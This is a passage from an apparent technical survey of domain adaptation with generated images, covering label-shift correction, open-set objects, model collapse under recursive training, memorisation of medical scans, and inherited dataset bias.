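Suppose 20 of 1,000 target images belong to a rare class, and a classifier trained on equal numbers of images per class recognises 90% of each class. It finds 18 of the 20 rare images but also labels 98 of the 980 common images as rare, so only 18 of its 116 "rare" predictions are correct. Its overall accuracy is 90%, while a classifier that labelled every image as common would score 98%. Under VisDA-2017's scoring, which averages over classes, the first classifier would get 90% and the second 50%. Class-averaged scoring therefore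 favours equal sampling, even though a user who has to follow up every "rare" prediction may not want it.

If the true proportions are known, no new images are necessary. The correction multiplies each predicted probability by the class's share of the target, divides by its share of the training set, and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$p_T(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p_G(y\mid x)\,\frac{P_T(y)}{P_G(y)} .$$

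The class proportions in the target domain are hard to estimate. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use the classifier's confusion rates on labelled source images. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of printers and 20% of projectors as printers, and it labels 40% of the target images as printers. If $p$ is the true share of printers, then $0.9p+0.2(1-p)=0.4$, which gives $p\approx 0.29$. The calculation requires the confusion rates to be the same in both domains. On VisDA-2017, the source-only network recognises just 6% of the trucks in the photographs. If it does much better on renderings, the estimated share of trucks would be much too low.

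DPTM also divides its edited images evenly among the classes. This works against confirmation bias, because a class that the classifier has stopped predicting still gets training images. But a class with no untrusted target images gets as many edited images as one with hundreds.

Objects outside the class list are a different problem, because they break the closed-set assumption that Qi and colleagues make for MUSE. An office webcam could record, say, a coffee machine, which is not among the 31 categories. What happens next depends on the method:

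- DCDM gives the coffee machine a pseudo-label, perhaps "printer", and the generator learns to draw coffee machines when the request is for printers.
- DPTM does the same if the classifier is very confident. Otherwise it edits the picture into one of the listed objects, which removes most of the problem.
- MUSE trains on the picture with the prompt "an image", so the coffee machine can influence the style it learns but gets no class label.

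With any of these, the final classifier must still give the coffee machine one of the 31 names, and MCC trains it to do so confidently. A researcher who suspects unknown objects should therefore look for them before adaptation, among the target pictures the source-only classifier is least certain about.

### Repeated training on generated images

Model collapse is the degradation that occurs when each generator trains on the output of the one before. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) showed that this gradually erases the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) replied that the experiments discarded the old data at each step, and that error stays bounded if new generated data are added to the real data.

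A small example shows the difference. Let the "generator" be an estimate of the average of some quantity, made from $n$ real measurements. It produces $n$ new values scattered around its estimate, and the next generator learns from those. If each generation uses only the newest values, every step adds an independent error of the same size, so the variance of the estimate after ten generations is ten times that of the first. If each generation keeps everything so far, the error added at step $i$ shrinks by a factor of $i$, and the variance grows by

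$$1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{k^2}\ <\ \tfrac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64 .$$

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this form for linear regression and saw the same contrast in language models, diffusion models of molecules and image autoencoders.

The bound covers random errors, but systematic flaws behave differently. Suppose every generator produces values with a spread 10% narrower than that of its training data. If each generation replaces the last, the spread falls to 35% of the original after ten generations. If real and generated data accumulate, the decline is much slower but does not stop, with the spread at 82% after ten generations and 67% after a hundred. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a related conclusion for regression in *Strong Model Collapse*, finding that even a small fixed fraction of generated data can prevent performance from improving as the training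 set grows.

UDA methods rarely train a generator on its own output. DCDM, Terra, VT-DUDA and MUSE each train a generator once on real benchmark images, then train a classifier once on its output. DPTM repeats its procedure ten times, but the diffusion model stays unchanged and only the classifier learns from the edited images. Morerio and colleagues do retrain their GAN continually, but always on real target images, so only the labels feed back into its training.

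Systematic flaws in generated images are a risk even in a single round of training. If the images vary too little or carry traces of the generator, adding more of them gives the flaw more weight and does not average it out. Real images in the training set dilute it. In the example, an even mixture of real and generated values has 95% of the original spread after one round.

Recursion could still occur in two ways. Someone might adapt to a second target by using the first target's generated images as the source, then repeat the process for a third. The pretrained generator may also have trained on web images that earlier generators made, and a user has little chance of checking this.

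### Memorised images and inherited bias

A generator that memorises medical scans can breach patients' privacy, whereas the main harm of memorising target images of staplers is an inflated benchmark score. For example, a hospital might adapt a classifier from another hospital's labelled scans and train a generator on its own unlabelled ones. If it then shares the generated images, or even just the small fine-tuned adapter, it could reveal recognisable scans of its patients.

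In *Beware of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Medical Images*, Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023) trained a diffusion model and a GAN on brain scans and chest X-rays, then compared every generated image with all the training images. The diffusion model was more likely than the GAN to have memorised its training data, especially with small datasets and with slices taken from the same 3D scan. FID would not detect this, because a generator that copies its training set gets an excellent score.

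The held-out half of the target images in the test protocol can also reveal copying of single images. Each generated image is matched to its nearest real image from either half. If the generator has not copied, about half of these matches should come from the training half. With 200 generated images, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so 70% of matches coming from the training half would be strong evidence of copying. For brain scans, all slices from one patient have to be in the same half, since two slices of one brain are nearly identical. In Office-31, all photographs of one physical object have to be in the same half, because each object appears in several photographs.

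Shorter fine-tuning reduces the risk that a generator copies its training images, and researchers can delete generated images that are too close to a training image. Prompt-only generation and SDGPA avoid this risk for target images because they use written descriptions instead. DPTM does not train its generator on target images either, but each edited image keeps the coarse colours and layout of a real one, which may reveal too much if the real image is a scan.

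Generated images can also carry over bias from the source domain. Qi and colleagues warn that VT-DUDA's images may do this or introduce correlations unrelated to the class. For example, a source hospital might scan its sickest patients on a portable machine that prints a marker in the corner. A translation method that preserves layout will keep the marker together with the label "pneumonia" in the target style. The classifier can then learn the marker and still score well on generated images. VT-DUDA's visual tokens could also pass on the marker.

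Pretraining also introduces biases. Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe the newer generators as collapsing towards a narrow range of attractive images, which are a poor match for photos from a cheap webcam. For pictures of people, the same tendency could leave out whole groups, and average accuracy on the target domain might hardly change if those groups are small.

Checking for inherited bias requires some labelled target images, grouped by an attribute such as the scanner or the patient's age. Without labels, a researcher can at least tabulate backgrounds, colours and markers by class in the generated set and look for pairings that should not be there. These pairings are often easy to break. For example, Bousmalis and colleagues gave their rendered objects random backgrounds, which would also stop a classifier from associating mugs with a white studio backdrop.
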